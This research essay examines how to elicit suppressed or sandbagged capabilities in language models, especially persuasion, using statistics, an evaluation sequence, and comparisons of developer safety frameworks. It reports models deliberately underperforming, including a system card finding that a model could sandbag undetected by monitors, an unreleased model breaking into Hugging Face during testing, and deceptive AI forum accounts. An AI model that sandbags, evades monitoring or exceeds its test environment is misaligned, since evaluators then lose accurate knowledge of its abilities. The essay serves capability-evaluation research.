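In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested several methods on models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the same Mistral model. In a prefill, the tester writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. Light fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights. The last method trains only selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words.

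| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Light fine-tuning | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

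In the study by Niyigaba and colleagues, fine-tuning did much worse on password-locked models than in the study by Le and colleagues, and worse than putting examples in the prompt. The models differ, but the amount of training data may also explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used only a small number of correct answers, while the 2024 study had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If a tester fine-tunes a model on a handful of examples and sees no gain, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

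Suppressed ability is harder to recover in circuit-broken models, and multiple-choice scoring can hide this. When Le and colleagues scored one such model only on its choice of answer, their method seemed to recover 89% of the performance gap. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and genuine recovery was 35%. A persuasion test would need the model to write coherently.

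### When a model underperforms on purpose

Researchers build these models partly to prepare for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Niyigaba and colleagues cite earlier work in which models underperformed in controlled settings without being told to.

Researchers instructed ordinary models to underperform, then tried to recover the lost accuracy. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general-knowledge exam by 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 36 points and Mistral-24B's by 44. No single method was best for both models, which is a good reason to try several.

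A planted ability may be easier to recover than one a model hides for its own reasons. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule that researchers have only recently taught it. In a toy version of the 2024 experiment, models that had learned the rule from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. Le and colleagues found that a steering direction learned from models told to underperform recovered almost nothing from models trained to do so. A method that recovers a planted ability could therefore still miss a natural one, although a method that fails on a planted ability is clearly unreliable.

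### Why recovery is harder in persuasion

None of these experiments hid an ability to persuade. Le and colleagues list open-ended writing as untested, and Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that persuasiveness has no gold standard to test against. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and recovering a hidden mathematical ability produces large differences in accuracy. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 30% to 80%, about 20 problems in each setup are enough to detect the increase reliably.

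People's opinions, by contrast, vary for many reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose the true effects of a model's messages have a standard deviation of 2 points, while individual reactions to the same message have one of 20 points. The share of the variation in scores that comes from the messages is:

2² / (2² + 20²) ≈ 1%

If a tester rewarded the model for each person's change of opinion, the reward would be almost entirely noise. Averaging the reactions of 100 people to each message would reduce the noise to 50% of the reward. The password-lock experiment scored 32,000 answers over its 50 rounds, so the same procedure with 100 people reading each message would need 3.2 million readings.

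Training can average out some of this noise, and a reward model can learn from many conversations, so the real requirement is probably much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. But noisy rewards can make reinforcement learning fail in tasks with answer keys. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), small Llama models learned substantially from noisy rewards or scarce data only after training on written-out reasoning.

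Researchers could test their methods on a password-locked model, one trained to persuade at full ability only when given a password. Suppose its messages move people by 10 points with the password and 5 without it. With 1,000 people per setup, a standard deviation of 25 points and starting opinions that explain half the variance, the 95% interval for an improvement would be about ±1.5 points. That is ±31 percentage points when expressed as a share of the 5-point hidden ability, so a method estimated to recover 80% of it might really recover anywhere from half to all.

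### How many people a one-point difference takes

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new prompt persuades people one point better than the old one on a scale from 0 to 100. Final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

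people per setup = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

= 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 1 = 9,800

The tester therefore needs 19,600 people in total. If the tester asks for people's opinions beforehand, and these explain half the variance in final ratings, adjusting for them halves the total to 9,800, or 4,900 per setup. At an assumed £3 per person, the experiment would then cost about £29,000.

| Difference to detect | People per setup, final ratings only | People per setup, adjusted for starting opinions |
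|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 1,225 |
| 3 points | 1,089 | 545 |
| 5 points | 392 | 196 |

The number of participants needed falls with the square of the difference to be detected, so a tester should decide in advance on the smallest difference worth finding. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a study designed to detect a 25% reduction in persuasion, or about 0.15 standard deviations. In its simulations, a 90% chance of detecting that reduction required 500 people per group, assuming that other measurements explained half the variance. The formula gives 467 for the same inputs. The researchers admit they had no scientific justification for choosing 25%.

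Testers can also collect more answers from each person. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers ran a pilot with 35 people and used it to simulate the full experiment 1,000 times. They then raised the number of questions per person from five to ten because this was an efficient way to gain precision. Adding questions works less well when each one involves a long conversation, since ten of them would exhaust most participants.

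Finding small gains takes a large study. Hackenburg and colleagues detected a gain of 0.8 points from choosing among drafts in an experiment with 19,812 people. In an earlier experiment with 27,605 people and a partly different set of company-trained models, the estimate was −0.08. A tester with 200 people per prompt would have had little chance of finding either result.

### A sequence for a model that scores low

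The table lists the steps a tester can take, starting with those that need the least new data. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has a working test. The explanations are those defined earlier, plus the possibility that the test can't detect skill.

| Step | What it can rule out | Cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the attempt rate | Open refusal, if the model nearly always tries | Hours, using existing transcripts | After about 200 labelled replies, which give the rate to within 7 percentage points |
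| Test a pre-mitigation version | Safety training as the cause, if the version tries every time and still scores low | One repeat of the test, plus access from the developer | After one repeat with attempts counted again |
| Vary the prompts | Inability, if one prompt works well | Days with simulated targets | When several quite different prompts fail to beat the best one by a margin set in advance |
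| Switch thinking on and off | The thinking setting as the cause, if both score low | One or two repeats | After comparing both settings on the best prompts, with replies of similar length |
| Fine-tune on a small set | Inability, if the effect rises after a few examples | Days or weeks, plus access to training | When ten times as many good examples add nothing in several runs |
| Include a model known to persuade | An insensitive test, if this model scores clearly higher | One extra model in each setup | If it also scores low, stop and repair the test |
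| Repeat with people | A weakness of the simulated target as the cause, if people also barely move | Usually hundreds or thousands of participants | When the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter |

The test should include a known persuader from the start, because if the test can't detect its skill, the other steps are pointless. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, although GPT-4 Turbo had persuaded readers in earlier research. The experiment detected a difference between two other models, so it had some sensitivity. GPT-4 may have had a poor prompt, or there may have been little room to change opinions on these issues.

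The same experiment shows why testers should count attempts again after changing a model. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a small Llama model already altered to refuse less, but it still declined an instruction to write more persuasively, so they had to train it to comply first. Training on persuasive arguments then increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the version trained only to comply. A further stage that taught it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the 95% interval on that comparison is roughly ±0.2, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain.

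The UK AI Security Institute recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot study and fixing glaring failures before trying the full range of prompting techniques. Its researchers record negative results as well as positive ones, which keeps colleagues from repeating failed attempts. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but it is unknown whether performance on persuasion tests would improve as much.

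Fine-tuning needs several runs and good examples. Niyigaba and colleagues fully fine-tuned one password-locked model and got an average accuracy of 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, so a single run could easily have misled the tester. The training method also matters. In the large experiments on people, choosing among drafts helped, but imitation added almost nothing.

METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could complete its elicitation procedure within a month, though finding and fixing failures takes a lot of labour. METR warns that the team may still underestimate the model's ability by missing an easily fixed weakness, or overestimate it by treating a real weakness as easy to fix. Two people labelling the same failures separately could catch some of these mistakes.

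A tester can stop early if any affordable setup produces an effect large enough to cause concern. Further testing would only help explain why the first test missed the effect.

If every setup scores low, the tester should repeat the original setup and the best one with people, and add a control group. If the best setup moves people 4 points more than the control, with 1,225 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 5.4 points on the assumptions used above. If only an effect of 15 points would cause concern, recruiting more people would waste money, because the remaining doubt is about setups that nobody tried, and a larger sample can't reduce it.

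## When a low score can support a safety decision

A developer has to decide about a release while some setups remain untried. The argument against relying on a low persuasion score has four steps:

1. The score came from one setup, or from a handful.
2. Other people can afford a better setup.
3. Better setups raise persuasion by amounts that matter to the decision.
4. The score therefore puts no upper limit on what the model can do, and a decision that rests on it may be wrong.

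The conclusion is modest because "may be wrong" gives no probability. A model that scores far below the level of concern is more likely to be safe than one that scores just below it, even if nobody has fully elicited either.

OpenAI has made a similar mistake outside persuasion. In 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

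### Objections and replies

For a closed model, it is partly fair to discount gains from fine-tuning, because most users can't change the weights. They can still write better prompts, build scaffolds and choose among drafts. Choosing among drafts as Hackenburg and colleagues did requires a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations, which a campaign might be able to pay for but a lone fraudster probably couldn't.

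Access can also change after release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), enabling fine-tuning or publishing the weights can make an earlier assessment out of date. The framework says testers should, for example, fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2025), criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

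A second objection is that the measured gains may not carry over to reasoning models. The information prompt helped the chat models in the largest study, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. This is a good reason not to assume that a given technique will help, but it is also evidence that the setup matters for a reasoning model, since a tester who used only the information prompt would have missed nearly half the effect. The objection is stronger for training, because researchers have not yet fine-tuned a frontier reasoning model for persuasion and measured how much more persuasive it became to people.

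The claim that more elicitation might help is also impossible to refute, because testers can always try another prompt. It would therefore count against every low score. Teams can address this by stating their elicitation budget. Suppose a team reports that two engineers worked for a month, with £30,000 for participants and access to a fine-tuning service, and found no setup that moved people by more than 6 points. Another team could prove them wrong by finding a setup that does on the same budget. If several teams try and fail, the claim becomes more credible.

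Finally, someone could object that heavy training produces a different model. If a developer trains a model on thousands of successful sales conversations, the model's score arguably reflects that training rather than the original model's ability. The score is still relevant to a decision to publish the weights, because other people will be able to do the same training. It is much less relevant if the developer will keep the weights private and offer no fine-tuning.

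Even if the developer publishes the weights, it should compare the result with what people can already do. Suppose the same training raises the new model's effect to 12 points and an older public model's to 9. Releasing the new model would then add 3 points to what a persuader could already achieve. OpenAI's framework makes a similar comparison when it accounts for the risk from models that other companies have already released.

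### How large a margin to leave

The tap-water example used a threshold of 15 points. Suppose a tester asks a model for single written messages with a basic prompt, and they move people by 4 points. The experiments on people give some idea of how much a better setup might add. Conversation instead of a single message gave a relative gain of up to 52%, choosing among drafts 32%, and the information prompt 27%. If the gains multiplied, the best effect would be:

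4 × 1.52 × 1.32 × 1.27 ≈ 10 points

This is still below 15. By the same calculation, a first score of about 5.9 would reach 15, and a first score of 8 would reach about 20. The estimate is rough because the gains come from different models and probably overlap. For example, choosing among drafts may add less if a good prompt has already improved all of them.

The calculation covers ordinary improvements to a working setup, but not repairs to a broken one. When Moore and colleagues showed o3 the information and preferences given to their rule-based target, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65%, about elevenfold. No reasonable margin would allow for a change that large, so a tester has to find and fix obvious failures before adding a margin.

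METR made a related recommendation after testing o3. According to OpenAI's summary in the o3 and o4-mini system card, outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model, and stronger assurances may require accounting for known elicitation gaps. A developer could do this by adding the measured gap to the score before comparing it with the threshold.

Deliberate underperformance needs separate treatment, because a model that hides its ability could defeat many test setups at once. OpenAI's framework allows evaluators either to use an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour or to assume a cautious upper limit instead of the measured score. Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to rule out deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing when researchers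 pushed it to evade them. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can hide its ability but don't show that it tends to.

A low score can support a safety decision if the tester has stated a threshold and a budget, shown that the test detects skilled persuaders, fixed the obvious failures and still found a result well below the threshold. The decision is valid only while its assumptions hold, so the developer should run the test again if it later offers fine-tuning or if someone publishes a much better scaffold.

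### OpenAI's claim of maximum elicitation

OpenAI's deep research card describes the same persuasion scores in two incompatible ways, as the maximum that elicitation can reach and as scores that better elicitation could raise substantially. For each of the three persuasion tests, OpenAI explained that it had not plotted a pre-mitigation version because the model does not refuse the task, so "the production models represent the maximum capability elicitation". At the end of the persuasion section, it wrote that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

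The statement about lower bounds is the correct one. In the score formula, a model that always tries has an attempt rate of 1, so its score equals its effect when attempting:

S = (1 × a) + (0 × b) = a

This rules out refusals as an explanation, but the model might still have a larger effect than a with another prompt, a few practice games or a scaffold that plans ahead. The elicitation gap, A(B) − a, could be any size.

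Even if a model does not refuse, it may not always try to persuade. When Dementaviciute and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it almost never refused openly but corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. A model can also finish a game without trying hard.

Perhaps OpenAI meant only that the released version would do at least as well as the pre-mitigation one. That reading removes the contradiction, but safety training can weaken a model without making it refuse. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of MakeMePay that safety mitigations may reduce a model's ability to manipulate. The unexplained drop in o3-mini's codeword score after safety training may be an example. OpenAI could have checked this for deep research by testing the pre-mitigation version, which it had already built.

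OpenAI put more work into eliciting other abilities. For the hacking and software tests, it manually adjusted the pre-mitigation model's settings and tools to improve its performance without browsing. It describes nothing similar for the persuasion tests. The scoring was also more generous in the hacking tests, where OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. In the codeword game it reported the average over single attempts, 24%. If every game had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one win in 12 would be:

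1 − 0.76¹² ≈ 96%

Some codewords are surely harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. The better scoring method depends on the threat. The 24% is the relevant figure for someone who has one chance to deceive a particular official, while the higher figure is relevant for a fraudster who writes to a dozen strangers and needs one to respond.

The mistaken claim probably didn't change OpenAI's decision, because the rules at the time allowed it to release a medium-risk model and it also relied on deep research being expensive and slow. The error would matter much more if a developer used the same reasoning to place a model just below a threshold.

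### What developers and regulators now require

Seven weeks after publishing the deep research system card, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached the medium level. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels in that revision, so a medium rating would have had no further effect even if persuasion had stayed in the framework.

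Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, tests that closely track it, and a severe enough outcome. The harm must also be something people couldn't cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but doesn't say which ones they fail.

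There is a reasonable case for that judgement. A single persuasive conversation is far from causing thousands of deaths, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within five to ten months. But someone who talks an employee into handing over a password doesn't need the effect to last. OpenAI partly recognizes this by including successful social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, which is on its list of abilities to study but not formally track. Persuasion itself isn't on that list.

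*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion to OpenAI's other policies. The company restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its products, sets rules for its models' behaviour, and investigates misuse such as influence operations. It also argues that many of the problems need solutions from society, and it supports work on labelling the origin of digital content. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

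These measures aim to prevent harmful use, and they can be useful whatever a model's ability. But they don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before release. The revision also set a standard for elicitation: testers use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. That standard applies only to the tracked abilities, so it has never covered persuasion.

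The first system card under the new rules, for o3 and o4-mini, assessed biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Two events prompted this, the Hugging Face break-in and evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and neither concerns persuasion. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, still used the existing framework. None of the seven safety points at the front of the card is about persuasion.

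Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of OpenAI's rules. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold. The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the kind of testing behind such judgements, which separately measures how often a model manipulates and how well the manipulation works.

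Separate measures help, but the Gemini 3 Pro result still needed a margin because its wide error bars didn't rule out a large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wide interval shouldn't count as evidence that nothing has changed, and if its upper end comes near the threshold, it is a reason to run a larger test.

Anthropic has studied persuasion without making it a condition of release. In 2024, it published a test in which Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as human writers. It left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the ability wasn't yet understood well enough. In outside tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always argued for conspiracy theories when told to. Refusals in one test are therefore weak evidence of a safeguard in another.

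Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must always assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the Act for such models from August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the code in 2025, so OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for the EU, although its own framework doesn't track it.

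The code also requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, so a signatory shouldn't rely on a single basic prompt. Companies report their assessments to the EU's AI Office but don't generally have to publish them in full, so outsiders may never learn which setups a company tried before it judged the risk acceptable.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Some writers think that laboratory tests instead exaggerate how much AI can influence people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the models can persuade but argues that getting someone's attention is harder. Unlike researchers, who pay people to talk to a chatbot, a campaign has to find people who will answer one.

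Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and found few. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted. Of those, 10–20% kept talking for an hour or more. In a campaign that contacted 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. The attention that an experiment supplies for free is worth a great deal:

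average effect per person contacted = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If the conversations moved people by 10 points and everyone who replied took part, the average effect would be 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. If better elicitation raised the effect to 12 points, the average would rise by only 0.03 points. Raising the reply rate to 5% instead would add 0.33 points, about ten times as much. For this kind of campaign, distribution matters far more than the elicitation gap.

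Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost heavily. But watching an AI-generated video is different from talking with a persuasive model, and nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI persuasion should have helped the Republicans. But polls miss for many reasons, and an average shift of 0.17 points would be too small to detect alongside a four-point polling error.

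Influence operations offer a more direct comparison. In OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that those operators failed to find an audience, but little evidence about later models or more skilled operators. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it detects.

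In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates with moderate uncertainty that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. AI beat professionals in controlled experiments, but Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world.

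Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion includes. Linch's definition covers capturing attention, building relationships and spreading ideas through a whole society. On that definition, a test that pays people to listen leaves out much of the ability, and a chatbot that nobody answers has failed at persuasion. If persuasion means changing the mind of someone who is already listening, the same chatbot never had a chance to persuade anyone. An evaluator should state which definition they are using before treating a model's limited influence in the world as evidence of weak ability.

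Linch also suspects that underelicitation affects both experiments and real campaigns. OpenAI's test placed GPT-4o's replies to ChangeMyView posts at about the 78th percentile among human replies. Researchers in Zurich later covertly ran AI accounts on the forum, some with invented identities such as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim, and Linch puts their success at the 98th percentile of users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's raters compared single replies, while the Zurich accounts changed the minds of real posters over many attempts. Still, an ethical laboratory test doesn't let a model lie about who it is, so it may understate what an unscrupulous user could achieve. Other researchers shouldn't repeat the Zurich study, because it didn't have the consent of the forum's users.

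Low influence so far is therefore open to the same objection as a low test score. It came from campaigns that used particular prompts, channels and staff, and others may do better. Lower costs could encourage them to try. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If a better prompt made each conversation 27% more effective at no extra cost, the AI range would fall to about $38 to $59.

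The attention problem is also much smaller in some settings than in an election. Someone already in a long chat with a fraudster is paying attention, and so is an employee who works with an AI assistant all day. A laboratory conversation resembles these situations more than it resembles an unsolicited text message. A developer could reasonably accept a high score when judging the risk of mass text campaigns but still worry about the same score in a companion app.

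Measuring influence in the world directly would take very large experiments. To include the people who never reply, researchers would have to compare everyone they contacted with everyone in a control group. With a standard deviation of 25 points and an average effect of 0.17, the sample-size formula gives:

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 0.17² ≈ 339,000

An experiment with a few thousand voters would almost certainly detect no effect, even if the model moved everyone who replied by the full 10 points.
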